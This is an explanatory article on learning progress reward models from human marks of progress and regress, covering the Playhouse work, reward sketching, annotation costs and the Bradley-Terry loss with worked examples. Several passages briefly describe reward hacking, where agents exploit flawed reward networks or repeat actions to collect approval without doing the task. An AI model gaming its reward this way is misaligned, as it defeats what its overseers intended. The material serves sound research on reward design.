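# Training reward models to track task progress from ordered pairs of moments

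## Progress rewards and the terms they rest on

A progress reward model is a neural network that scores how far an agent has got with its task. It takes in the record of events up to some moment and outputs one number, which should rise as the agent gets closer to finishing and fall when it moves further away. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, can then reward the agent for each rise and penalize it for each fall. The network learns what counts as progress from people who watch recordings and point it out, so nobody has to define progress in code.

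Suppose a person asks an agent in a simulated room to put a cup on a shelf. The agent looks around, finds the cup on a table, picks it up, carries it towards the shelf, and drops it on the floor along the way. Anyone watching can tell roughly when things got better or worse. Picking up the cup helped, and dropping it undid that progress. It is harder to say whether looking around helped. A program that only checks at the end whether the cup is on the shelf gives this attempt a zero, the same score it would give an agent that never moved.

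### The terms of reinforcement learning

At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image and the words spoken so far, and responds with an action. Its policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action it could take. An episode is one run from start to finish. An observation usually doesn't capture the full state of the environment. For example, when the agent turns away from a table, a cup on the table is still there but no longer in the image. A progress score must therefore depend on all the observations up to a given moment. The utility, written $U$, is the single number the network outputs for an episode up to that moment.

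The return is the sum of the rewards $r_t$ that the agent collects, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts towards the return, which is the discounted sum of rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds about 0.37 to the return at the start; with $\gamma = 0.9$ it adds less than 0.00003. Training changes the policy to raise the expected return. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) defines two further quantities based on the return. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state if it keeps to its policy. The advantage of an action is how much its expected return exceeds the policy's average from the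 same state.

A reward is sparse when it is zero at almost every step, and dense when it is nonzero at most steps. Zhang and colleagues use the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* as their recurring example of a hard task, largely because its score rarely changes. The cup task has the same problem if the only reward is a 1 for a cup on the shelf. An untrained agent may go through thousands of episodes without receiving that 1, and until it does, it can't use the reward to tell a near miss from aimless wandering. A dense reward for progress would already be positive when the agent picks up the cup.

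Such a reward is often too hard to write by hand. A programmer with access to the simulator's coordinates could probably write one for the cup on the shelf. But DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, wanted agents that could respond to whatever a person asked, such as a request to set a cup down nearby. There are many ways to phrase that request and to satisfy it. The cup's colour should make no difference, and somebody has to decide what "near" means. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give scrambling an egg and cleaning a table as tasks whose reward would have to be a function of a robot's sensors that nobody knows how to write. A rough version of the reward often leads to reward hacking, meaning behaviour that earns high reward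 without accomplishing the intended task.

Imitation is an alternative to training with a reward. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to reproduce recorded human actions. Zhang and colleagues explain that small errors carry the agent into situations the recordings never covered, where it makes more errors. Behavioural cloning also needs someone who can demonstrate the task, and people can judge some tasks that they can't demonstrate, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot.

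### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano and colleagues built on that ability to recognise. They were the first to make learning from human preferences work at the scale of deep reinforcement learning, though others had used the approach before. Their system showed a person two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and the person chose the better one, called them equal, or declined to compare them. A network learned to assign a reward to each step so that the clip people chose usually had the higher total. Meanwhile, the agent trained on that reward and supplied new clips. With 700 labels, the method nearly matched training on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

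"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. Predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting scores on the robotics tasks, but neither was consistently better on Atari games.

To learn from choices, the network needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives it in a few lines. Give each option a positive strength $p$, and assume that the chance of choosing A over B is A's share of the two strengths, $p_A/(p_A + p_B)$. Write each strength as $p = e^{U}$, so that $U$ can be any number, positive or negative. Then divide top and bottom by $e^{U_A}$:

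$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{U_A}}{e^{U_A} + e^{U_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U_A - U_B)}} = \sigma(U_A - U_B)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If $U_A = 2.0$ and $U_B = 0.5$, the difference is 1.5 and the model predicts that people will choose A about 82% of the time. Adding 100 to both utilities doesn't change this probability, so the model cannot recover the absolute level of $U$. Doubling the original utilities raises the probability to about 95%.

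The size of a difference is easy to misinterpret. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the same formula another way, by assuming that every option has a fixed utility and that each annotator misjudges it by some personal error. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, the share of annotators who choose A is $\sigma(U_A - U_B)$. On this reading, a large gap in utility means that annotators would seldom disagree about the pair, but not necessarily that much work was done between the two moments. Nearly everyone will agree that holding the cup is better than not holding it, and that alone can push the two utilities far apart, even if most of the task still lies ahead.

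Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model for language models only needs to order responses correctly, because it is used to pick the better one. This argument applies only partly to an agent that receives differences in $U$ as reward, because the sizes of those differences affect which risks are worth taking.

There is some evidence that people reward progress without being asked to. In the driving game *Enduro*, the agent scores by passing other cars, but it rarely does so by random exploration. Christiano and colleagues found that their labellers tended to favour any movement towards passing a car, and the agent trained on those judgments beat one trained by a standard algorithm on the game's own score.

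Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, explain why this fits poorly with the standard formula for clips, which adds up the reward inside a clip and ignores whether the agent's situation was better at the end than at the start. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, while another car escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape lowers the reward and the approaching crash has not yet done so, so the first clip has the higher sum, although most people would presumably prefer the second.

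Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret instead, which for predictable environments is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{reward in the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

where $V^*$ is the value of a state under the best possible policy. Take a task that charges 1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, and two clips of two steps that both begin ten steps away. Each clip has a summed reward of −2. The clip that ends eight steps from the goal has a regret of $-10 - (-2 - 8) = 0$, and the clip that ends twelve steps away has a regret of $-10 - (-2 - 12) = 4$. When the reward inside two clips is equal, the whole difference between them lies in how much the situation improved from start to end. The regret model also predicted the human preferences that Knox and colleagues collected in a grid world better than summed reward did. That is decent support for the idea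 that people looking at behaviour are already judging progress, though a grid world is a long way from a furnished room.

### Two moments instead of two episodes

Clips of a second or two suit behaviour such as running or driving, where a short stretch shows most of what matters. Carrying out a spoken request in a furnished room takes longer, so the natural comparison would be between whole episodes. The Interactive Agents Team found this comparison hard for people to make, because each five-minute episode had its own room layout, instructions and conversation. There is no sensible way to say, for example, whether an agent that put a cup on a shelf but then gave a wrong answer about the colour of a ball did better than one that built half a tower in another room.

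The problem mostly doesn't arise with language models, because a developer can give a model the same text twice and compare the two responses. Here, someone would have to restore the room exactly and a person would have to hold the same conversation again. With a physical robot, somebody would have to put every object back by hand. Even from an identical start, two long interactions would soon diverge. Christiano and colleagues also did without resets, so their clips generally began from different states, which they concede makes comparisons harder to interpret. Their method still worked, but they used very short clips and a single task at a time.

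The Interactive Agents Team compared two moments of the same episode. The room, the instruction and the person giving it stay the same, so the moments differ only in what the agent has done in between. In the cup task, the agent is closer to success just after picking up the cup than just before, and further from success after dropping the cup than while carrying it. Each judgment orders two moments, and the Bradley-Terry formula applies with $U$ at the two moments in place of the utilities of two options. The team called this method Inter-temporal Bradley-Terry modelling.

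Annotators who have followed an episode from the beginning also need less time to understand the moments they mark, because they already know what is going on. Christiano and colleagues found that people comparing very short clips spent most of their time working out what was happening, and that their network learned much less from each comparison of single frames than from each comparison of clips. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), however, recommends comparisons between single states, such as single video-game frames, as easy to collect and rich in training signal.

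Judgments within an episode don't directly show whether one episode went better than another, so each episode could in principle carry its own arbitrary constant in $U$. The constant cancels when the reward is a difference within one episode, but it makes raw utilities a poor way to rank separate attempts. The method also depends on people recognising progress when it happens. If the agent has to put the cup down to move a chair out of the way, an annotator may well mark that as a loss, and the Interactive Agents Team warn that an agent trained on such marks could avoid a step it needs.

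The difficulty with comparing whole episodes may not be general, since the team report it from experience with their own simulator. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage, for language models, in restricting comparisons to responses to the same prompt. However, their argument is about what a statistical model can extract from a judgment once somebody has made it, and people struggle to make the judgment at all when comparing two unrelated five-minute episodes.

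### Why not score each action?

Instead of making comparisons, a person could praise or scold the agent as it acts. It is hard to know what this feedback measures, and researchers have interpreted it in at least three ways. Pilarski and colleagues (2011) treated it as the reward itself, with +0.5 for approval, −0.5 for disapproval and 0 for silence. TAMER, an algorithm by Knox and Stone (2009), treats it as a value-like forecast of how good the action is in the long run, and the agent picks the action with the highest predicted feedback. COACH, introduced by MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, treats it as advantage, meaning how much better the action was than what the agent usually does.

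The choice matters because people's feedback shifts with what they have just seen. MacGlashan and colleagues had online workers train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing certain cells. In the first two episodes the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third it behaved passably for every group, and the workers rated its first step, which was always the same, on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was +9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after passable behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour. An algorithm that treats these ratings as a fixed reward therefore learns partly from the dog's earlier behaviour.

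Treating praise as reward has a second problem, which MacGlashan and colleagues call positive reward cycles. If the agent gets approval every time it picks up the cup and nothing for putting it back, it does best by picking the cup up over and over. If the reward is instead the change in $U$, the agent loses as much when $U$ falls as it gained when $U$ rose. This is closely related to potential-based shaping, which adds such changes to an existing task reward without altering the best policy.

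A mark of progress defines what the annotator is judging a little more precisely than praise does. It means that the task is in a better state now than at an earlier moment in the same recording, and that moment is available to check against. I would not assume that this removes the effect seen with the dog.

 Annotators can still slip into grading effort or surprise.

The Interactive Agents Team first trained an agent by behavioural cloning on recordings of people, then recorded people giving it tasks. Annotators marked the moments in these recordings where the agent made progress or regressed. A network learned a utility $U$ that orders pairs of moments as the marks imply. The team then trained the agent further with reinforcement learning, using the change in $U$ at each step as the reward, and people judged the resulting agent in live interaction.

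## Collecting marks of progress and regress

The Interactive Agents Team recorded their episodes in the Playhouse, a simulated house full of objects that players can pick up and move. One player, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions, and the other, the solver, responds. Some setters could ask for whatever they liked, while others followed a prompt, such as to have the solver hand them something, sometimes with a restriction on wording, such as identifying objects by colour. Episodes lasted five minutes, and the setter decided when to move on to the next request, so a recording can contain several tasks. Progress always means progress on the current request.

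Raters watched these recordings afterwards from the solver's point of view, with the dialogue alongside. They moved the mouse left or right to go backwards or forwards through the episode, and clicked on a moment to give it a positive or negative mark. They chose which moments to mark.

### The written criteria

The team asked for a progress mark when the solver completed an instruction or got closer to completing it, and a regress mark when it made a clear mistake or did anything irrelevant to the instruction. In their example, the instruction was to "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom". Picking up the duck, moving into the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf each earn a progress mark. Picking up another object, wandering into a different room, leaving the duck anywhere but the shelf, saying something random and knocking things over each earn a regress mark. Read literally,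 the list gives the solver a progress mark for entering the bedroom even if it hasn't found the duck yet.

When an instruction involved dialogue, raters followed a stricter rule and marked every utterance by the solver, positive if it was correct and relevant and negative otherwise. If the setter asks whether there is a purple rocket in a room that has one, "yes" gets a progress mark and "no" a regress mark. Clarifying questions also count as progress, such as asking whether the setter means the white ball or the red one when told to put a ball in a box. If the solver then says "three beds", it gets a regress mark because the remark is irrelevant to the task.

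The team collected 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, which total roughly 30,000 hours of recordings. That is 14 marks per episode, or about one every 21 seconds. Each episode had 1.2 raters on average, so at most a fifth of the episodes had more than one.

### Where the episodes came from

In some episodes a person played the solver, and these mostly show long stretches of competent behaviour, including the completion of tasks that a weak agent would seldom finish. In others the solver was the agent trained by behavioural cloning, so raters saw the mistakes that this particular agent makes. Both kinds of episode matter because a reward model learned from human judgments is only useful for behaviour close to what people have judged. The Interactive Agents Team concede that annotation is therefore a recurring expense, since the agent's behaviour changes as it trains.

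In another set of episodes, two people were paired with one agent. The second person, the co-pilot, watched through the agent's viewpoint. When the agent was clearly failing, the co-pilot took over its body, completed the task, and handed back control. During the takeover, the software fed the co-pilot's actions to the agent as if they were its own, which kept its memory of the episode consistent. These recordings contain a mistake and its repair in the same room and under the same request, so they provide the network with regress and progress marks close together.

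If the marks turn from negative to positive whenever a person takes over, the reward model might learn to reward human-looking movement instead of progress. Episodes in which the agent succeeds on its own, or a person makes mistakes, should reduce this risk.

Takeovers are now common in robotics. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which two people supervise twelve robots. One person walks the floor, resets the scenes and calls for takeovers, and the other controls the failing robot remotely. A learned model then divides the robots' own recordings into stretches of progress, idling, failure and recovery, because inspecting all the recordings by hand would take too long.

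### Drawing a curve instead

Three years before the Playhouse work, a different DeepMind group asked annotators for a value at every frame. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) worked with a robot arm that lifted and stacked coloured blocks in a basket. Annotators scrubbed through a video and drew a curve between 0 and 1 to show how close the robot was to its goal, reserving the top of the scale for frames in which it had achieved that goal. A typical 20-second episode had 200 frames, and one person could label hundreds of frames per minute.

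A sketch seems to contain much more information than a handful of clicks, but Cabi and colleagues could only rely on part of it. Annotators agreed well about which of two moments in an episode was better. They were often inconsistent about the overall scale, so that a half-finished task might get 0.4 from one person and 0.6 from another. The team therefore trained the network to order moments within an episode, and did not ask it to reproduce the drawn values. If the sketch puts frame $x_q$ more than 0.2 above frame $x_t$, the loss for that pair is

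$$\max\{0,\; r(x_t) - r(x_q) + 0.1\}$$

where $r$ is the network's score. The loss is zero once the better frame scores at least 0.1 higher than the worse one. Pairs that lie within 0.2 of each other in the sketch contribute nothing, so a slightly shaky hand does no harm.

A second part of the loss deals with success by training frames sketched above 0.85 to score at least 0.9 and frames sketched below 0.85 to score at most 0.7. This gives all episodes a common reference point, which the marks of progress and regress do not provide.

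Annotators needed to sketch only a small share of the data. For the stacking task, they sketched 1,201 of about 37,900 episodes, and the trained network scored the rest. Agents trained on these scores, without further practice on the robot, stacked the blocks in 60% of trials with ordinary objects and lifted a block in 80%. Both figures are rough because each comes from only ten starting positions.

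The reward network usually needed two or three rounds of sketching and training. Early networks gave high scores to some unwanted behaviours, and the agents exploited these errors. Annotators then sketched episodes that showed the problem, and the team retrained the network. In a separate experiment, the robot learned to insert a USB key while a person corrected the reward during training. The person started with 100 sketched demonstrations and added about 65 sketches, and the success rate passed 80% within eight hours.

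Cabi and colleagues warn that sketching suits only tasks in which people can reliably compare two moments. Their counterexamples are walking, because it repeats the same cycle, and tasks in which speed matters. Marks should have the same limitation, since no point in a stride is obviously further along than another.

### Marks, curves or intervals

In *Grana*, Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of different kinds of annotation. Twelve annotators used four interfaces to annotate 100 recordings of robot manipulation. Two reviewers checked each annotation and accepted it if it followed the written protocol without needing revision.

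| What the annotator provides | Accepted | Minutes of work per minute of video |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical progress scores | 76% | 2.6 |
| Boundaries between subtasks | 96% | 1.1 |
| Intervals of poor or regressing execution | 90% | 1.4 |
| Boundaries and intervals together | 90% | 1.5 |

Numerical scores took longest and needed the most correction. Acceptance shows only that people followed the rules, which is weak evidence that their labels were right. Typing in scores also differs somewhat from drawing a curve freehand. Still, the result fits with the inconsistent scales in the sketches, and *ARM* (2026) replaces frame-by-frame scores with three labels (advancing, regressing and stagnating) for much the same reasons.

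Marks also suit the Playhouse episodes better than a curve from 0 to 1. A curve assumes a single goal, so it isn't clear what an annotator should draw when the setter changes the request halfway through. With marks, the annotator starts judging against the new request.

Marks of progress and regress don't record how much progress was made or lost. Suppose a robot is assembling a model aeroplane in nine subtasks, has finished six, and drops the screw it was about to insert for the seventh. The rater marks this as regress, and would use the same mark if a wing fell off. Cao and colleagues instead compute a progress value from the subtask boundaries and the marked intervals. In their worked example, progress falls from about 6.9 subtasks to 6 when the screw slips, because the robot loses its work on the screw but keeps credit for the six finished subtasks. Progress then stays at 6 while the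 robot fetches a drill it can't use yet, and rises again once it recovers the screw.

This curve is more sensible than the one most people would draw by hand, but someone must supply an ordered list of subtasks, and finished subtasks must stay finished. Writing such a list is reasonable for a robot that assembles the same aeroplane many times, but a setter in the Playhouse may ask for anything, and nobody has written down the steps.

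### People or models as annotators

If people needed 1.5 minutes per minute of video, a single pass over the Playhouse episodes would take about 45,000 hours of work. Clicking on moments may well be quicker, but it would still take a lot of work, which makes it tempting to use a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, instead.

Such models now do this fairly well. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and an independent human annotator chose the same main category for 87.56% of 8,146 robot recordings, although third-party reviewers sided with the human in 1,079 of the 1,370 cases referred to them. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, adds that a reward model trained on another model's labels inherits that model's errors. These errors are hard to spot if the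 developers then test the reward model against labels from a related model, since both sets of labels may share the same bias.

A model isn't always cheaper than a person, either. Cao and colleagues estimate that having GPT-6 Astra score a 340-second recording once per second costs about $38. At the rate they measured, a person would need eight and a half minutes, so the model only saves money if the person costs more than about $270 an hour. The model's cost is high because every score requires two separate calls with 32 images each. Asking a model to read a whole recording and list the important events should take far fewer calls, and smaller models that run locally cost much less.

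### Late marks and disagreement

A rater may click a second after the solver has picked up the cup. The Interactive Agents Team order two moments by the marks between them, so a late mark can mislabel a pair. A pair of moments just before and just after the pick-up has no mark between them, so it appears to show no change. A pair just before and just after the late click appears to show progress, although the solver was holding the cup the whole time. Pairs that are further apart keep the right label. Marks are 21 seconds apart on average, so an error of one second should mislabel only a small share of the pairs.

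Marking too early is probably worse than marking too late. The network only receives the observations up to a given moment, so an early mark trains it to raise $U$ for a success that hasn't happened yet. It may then reward a hand for reaching for the cup.

Recorded video reduces both problems because raters can go back and look again. The annotators for *ACAP* (2026), a study of coding agents that control robots, step through individual frames to find when the robot first reaches a milestone. They also use written criteria for each task. When a robot puts four flowers in a vase, for instance, each flower counts for 25%, but only once the robot has let go of it.

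Careful timing doesn't help if raters disagree about what they saw, and numerical scales are particularly prone to disagreement. In the first training round for *RoboJudge* (2026), which concerns artificially generated videos of robots, annotators scored practice videos from 1 to 5. Their scores matched in only 32.8% of comparisons and were within one point of each other in 76.2%. Agreement improved over three further rounds with feedback, so much of the initial disagreement came from how people read the scale.

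Projects with fewer recordings can have several people check each one. For *RoboGaze* (2026), which also deals with generated videos, two people annotated every clip independently and a senior annotator merged their work. If both had marked an event and their time spans overlapped by at least 60% of the combined span, the senior annotator joined the two spans, and otherwise treated them as separate events. The annotators for *FLORA* (2026) enter the start and end of each action in a table, and must describe the visible problem whenever they call an action suboptimal or failed. Writing a reason takes longer than clicking a label, but it lets a reviewer see why the annotator objected.

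The Interactive Agents Team put their effort into covering more episodes instead. This choice is defensible because the noise from raters missing an event or clicking on the wrong sign largely averages out over five million marks. Collecting more marks does not remove errors that most raters make for the same reason, and the written criteria are a likely source of such errors.

### Harmless actions with negative marks

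Under the Playhouse criteria, a regress mark can mean that the task is in a worse state, or only that the solver did something irrelevant. Dropping the duck behind a sofa, which sets the task back, gets the same mark as walking into the kitchen on the way to the bedroom, which only delays it by a few seconds. Both marks train the network to lower $U$.

Penalizing delay has some merit, since it gives the agent a reason to get on with the task, and a person who asked for a duck presumably wants it soon. But the solver may not know where the duck is. If it has to search three rooms, a rater who follows the examples closely could mark each wrong room as regress, and an agent trained on those marks would learn to search less. The criteria also leave open the first section's question of whether looking around helps.

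Several robotics projects from 2026 distinguish wasted effort from lost progress. Cao and colleagues label holding a screw at the wrong angle "suboptimal" and reserve "regressed" for physical failures such as dropping it. Nie and colleagues count a failed grasp as regression only if the robot was already holding the object. The Playhouse raters could have applied a similar rule, leaving harmless detours unmarked and marking regress only when the solver had undone something.

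### When the task requires a step back

Even with a sharper distinction between waste and loss, raters would face a harder problem, because a solver sometimes has to undo work to make progress. If the setter wants a tower with a blue block at the bottom and the solver has already stacked three other blocks, it has to take them down first. Each removal looks like damage, so a rater might place three regress marks before the first progress mark.

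The same problem arises when the agent has to put down a cup before it can move a chair. The Interactive Agents Team call an agent trained on such marks myopic, and suggest that people may tend to judge what they can see at the moment because that is easier than working out the long-term consequences.

The agent could recover the loss if a larger rise in $U$ follows the fall. But the training treats every mark as equally important, and one mark for the finished tower may not outweigh three for the demolition. Discounting also reduces the value of the later rise. The team used a discount factor of 0.96, which halves the value of a reward in 17 steps. If taking down the tower gives a reward of -1 and rebuilding it properly gives a reward of 2, the agent does better by leaving the tower alone whenever the second reward is 17 or more steps away.

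Raters could prevent some of this by skipping ahead in the recording, seeing that the solver rebuilt the tower correctly, and going back to mark the demolition as progress. The criteria allow this, because removing the blocks did bring the solver closer to completing the instruction. However, they don't require raters to look ahead, and a rater who marks the video in a single pass will often not know what the solver is about to do.

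The team's own solution is to collect human judgments over longer stretches of interaction. A rater who compares the original tower with the finished one has no reason to penalize the steps in between. But this would leave fewer judgments to learn from, and progress marks were supposed to replace scarce feedback. In the team's later tests with live agents, people gave about 3.5 instructions per episode. One judgment per instruction would give three or four labels per episode instead of the current 14, and each would cover almost a minute and a half without indicating which actions helped.

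Other ways of measuring progress run into the same difficulty. Liang and colleagues discuss a robot that has to pull back to get a better grip. A model that measures how closely the scene resembles the goal can score the retreat as lost progress. A model trained on the timing of demonstrations can count it as progress even if it serves no purpose. A model that follows a written procedure can score it correctly if the procedure includes that step. For the tower, somebody would have to notice that the blue block was missing from the bottom and list "take down the old tower" as a subtask before annotation began.

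## Training the network on pairs of moments

A mark gives only an ordering between the moments before it and the moments after it, not a target value for the network. The Interactive Agents Team turned these orderings into a training loss in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

### The algorithm

The algorithm takes an episode with its marks and goes through every pair of moments $t_1 < t_2$. For each pair, the network computes $U_1$, the utility of the episode up to $t_1$, and $U_2$, the utility up to $t_2$. The loss depends on the marks between them:

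- If there are only progress marks, the loss is $-\log \sigma(U_2 - U_1)$.
- If there are only regress marks, the loss is $-\log \sigma(U_1 - U_2)$.
- If there are marks of both signs, there is no loss, and the pair has no effect on training.
- If there are no marks, the loss is a penalty on any difference between $U_1$ and $U_2$.

The optimiser then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss. The team trained on batches of 96.

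In the first case, $\sigma(U_2 - U_1)$ is the Bradley-Terry probability that a rater prefers the later moment. The loss is 0.05 if $U_2$ is 3 higher than $U_1$, 0.69 if they are equal, and 3.05 if $U_2$ is 3 lower. The loss does not depend on how many progress marks lie between the two moments.

A pair can also span two requests. Suppose the solver puts the cup on the shelf, the setter asks for a duck, and the solver picks up the duck. If all the marks are positive, $U$ has to be higher when the solver is holding the duck than when it had just put the cup on the shelf. $U$ is therefore more like a running total of progress over the episode than the percentage of the current request completed.

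A single click can order thousands of pairs. The reward model reuses the design of an agent that the same team described in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021). That agent receives 3.75 observations per second, so a five-minute episode has 1,125 moments and about 632,000 pairs. Marks are 21 seconds apart on average, or about 80 observations. If a progress mark has a regress mark 80 observations away on either side, it orders 80 × 80 = 6,400 pairs. These pairs all come from one rater's opinion about one event, so they are worth much less than 6,400 separate judgments. The count would be lower if the team cut episodes into shorter stretches for training. The team lists a sequence length of 50 observations, about 13 seconds, but only for the agent.

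The paper also gives the loss as an equation, which doesn't match the algorithm. For a progress mark between an earlier moment $t$ and a later moment $t'$, the printed term is $\ln \sigma(U_t - U_{t'})$. Compared with the algorithm's loss, it lacks the minus sign and swaps the two utilities. Minimising this term raises the later moment's utility relative to the earlier one's, but the term has no lower limit. It is about −10 when the later moment leads by 10 and about −100 when it leads by 100. A pair in the wrong order adds at most 0 to the loss, so the optimiser could keep lowering the loss forever by widening the gap in pairs that the network already ranks correctly. Maximising the term would train the network to rank the earlier moment higher. The algorithm's version is the standard loss and presumably the one the team ran, so the calculations below use it.

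### Ten pairs from five moments

Five moments from the cup task serve as an example. At moment 0 the solver has just heard the request, and at moment 1 it is standing at the table. At moment 2 it is holding the cup, at moment 3 it has almost reached the shelf, and at moment 4 the cup is on the floor. The rater placed a progress mark between moments 1 and 2 and a regress mark between moments 3 and 4.

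| Marks between the two moments | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Progress only | (0,2), (0,3), (1,2), (1,3) |
| Regress only | (2,4), (3,4) |
| None | (0,1), (2,3) |
| Both, so no loss | (0,4), (1,4) |

The progress mark orders four pairs and the regress mark only two, because the recording ends soon after the drop. Raters can't make one mark stronger than another, but a mark has more influence if there are long stretches on both sides without a mark of the opposite sign.

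Suppose a partly trained network gives the five moments the utilities $U = (0,\ 0.2,\ 1.2,\ 1.0,\ 0.5)$. The losses for the pairs on either side of the two marks are

$$L_{1,2} = -\log \sigma(1.2 - 0.2) = \log(1 + e^{-1.0}) \approx 0.313$$

$$L_{3,4} = -\log \sigma(1.0 - 0.5) = \log(1 + e^{-0.5}) \approx 0.474$$

Both pairs are already in the right order. The second loss is larger because the gap is smaller.

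The gradient shows how strongly each pair pushes its two utilities apart. If $d$ is the gap in the correct direction, the slope of the loss is $-(1 - \sigma(d))$. For the pair (1,2) this comes to −0.269, so the pair pushes $U$ at moment 2 up with strength 0.269 and $U$ at moment 1 down equally hard. The pair (3,4) pushes moment 3 up and moment 4 down with strength 0.378. Adding up the pushes from all six ordered pairs gives:

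| Moment | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current utility | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Combined push | −0.50 | −0.58 | +0.83 | +0.96 | −0.71 |

Moment 3 has a lower utility than moment 2 but gets a stronger push upwards, so their utilities move closer together. The utilities of moments 0 and 1 also converge. The ordered pairs alone therefore flatten the unmarked stretches somewhat. In practice the optimiser changes parameters that all five utilities share, so it can't carry out these pushes exactly.

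The factor $1 - \sigma(d)$ also determines how much each pair affects the network as training goes on. It is close to 1 for a pair that is badly out of order, 0.5 for a tie, and close to 0 once the network ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as an implicit form of hard-example mining, because training concentrates on the pairs that the network hasn't learned yet. Mislabeled pairs also look like hard examples, so training concentrates on them too.

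### What the order of moments leaves open

The network gets all six ordered pairs right as long as it ranks moments 2 and 3 above moments 0, 1 and 4. The algorithm drops the pair of moments 0 and 4 because it spans both marks, so nothing determines their order. The pair would be hard to use, because two marks of opposite sign aren't enough to tell whether the task is better or worse off overall. But dropping it means the network never learns how a loss compares in size with a gain.

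For example, the utilities $(0, 0, 3, 3, 2)$ and $(0, 0, 3, 3, -6)$ both agree with every label. Picking up the cup raises utility by 3 in both cases, but dropping it lowers utility by 1 in the first and 9 in the second. Suppose the agent drops 40% of the cups it picks up. Ignoring discounting, picking up a cup changes utility by an average of $3 - 0.4 \times 1 = 2.6$ in the first case and $3 - 0.4 \times 9 = -0.6$ in the second, so in the second case the agent would do better to leave the cup on the table. The ratio of gains to losses also affects whether an agent can gain utility by repeatedly picking up and dropping the same cup.

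The second set of utilities has the lower loss, 0.19 compared with 0.82, although no rater judged how bad the drop was. The loss keeps falling as the utility of moment 4 falls, because no comparison penalizes making it lower.

The overall scale has the same problem. Doubling all five utilities in the worked example reduces the total loss on the ordered pairs from 2.14 to 1.06, and doubling them again reduces it further. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) cites a 1957 result by Ford on when the best-fitting utilities are finite and unique, up to a shared constant. If each comparison is drawn as an arrow from winner to loser, it must be possible to get from every item to every other by following the arrows. The cup example fails this condition because all the arrows start at moments 2 and 3 and end at moments 0, 1 and 4.

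Ranked players usually meet this condition because weaker players sometimes win, and how often they win determines the gap. Sun and colleagues describe a public ranking of 130 language models based on more than 1.7 million comparisons, with over 26,000 per model on average. A moment in a recording, by contrast, happens once, and usually only one rater has marked it. Sun and colleagues point out that, for reward models in general, comparisons this sparse are useful only because a network predicts utilities from features of the items and can therefore apply what it learned from one item to others.

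That sharing can also supply the missing upsets. If the solver picks up the right object in thousands of episodes and raters mistakenly mark 1% of these events as regress, the best-fitting gap for that event is $\ln(0.99/0.01) \approx 4.6$. If they get 10% wrong, it is about 2.2. At a gap of 5, one wrong label pushes the gap down as strongly as 148 correct labels push it up. The reward for an event therefore depends partly on how consistently raters mark it, so an obvious event can earn more reward than a less obvious one that matters more to the task.

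### What the optimiser fills in

The training procedure partly determines whatever the raters left open. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that training a reward model in this way is logistic regression on differences, so results about logistic regression should be some guide. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) found that when a linear model can classify all its training examples correctly, gradient descent makes its parameters grow without limit, but their direction settles on the solution with the largest margin.

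In the cup example, if the optimiser could set the five utilities freely, the largest-margin solution would be proportional to $(-0.4, -0.4, 0.6, 0.6, -0.4)$. The drop then lowers the utility by exactly as much as the pick-up raised it. This is sensible if the cup lands unbroken on the floor, but the solution would be the same if the cup had shattered, because the marks would be the same.

A real reward model may not behave this way. The proof by Soudry and colleagues covers only linear models and a restricted kind of deep network, and even for those, convergence is very slow. The Playhouse network is also trained on other episodes, many of which probably show the solver picking up an object from the floor, and these may help it place moment 4. However, its memory also includes the solver dropping the cup, so it can give the scene a different utility from that of a cup that was on the floor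 all along.

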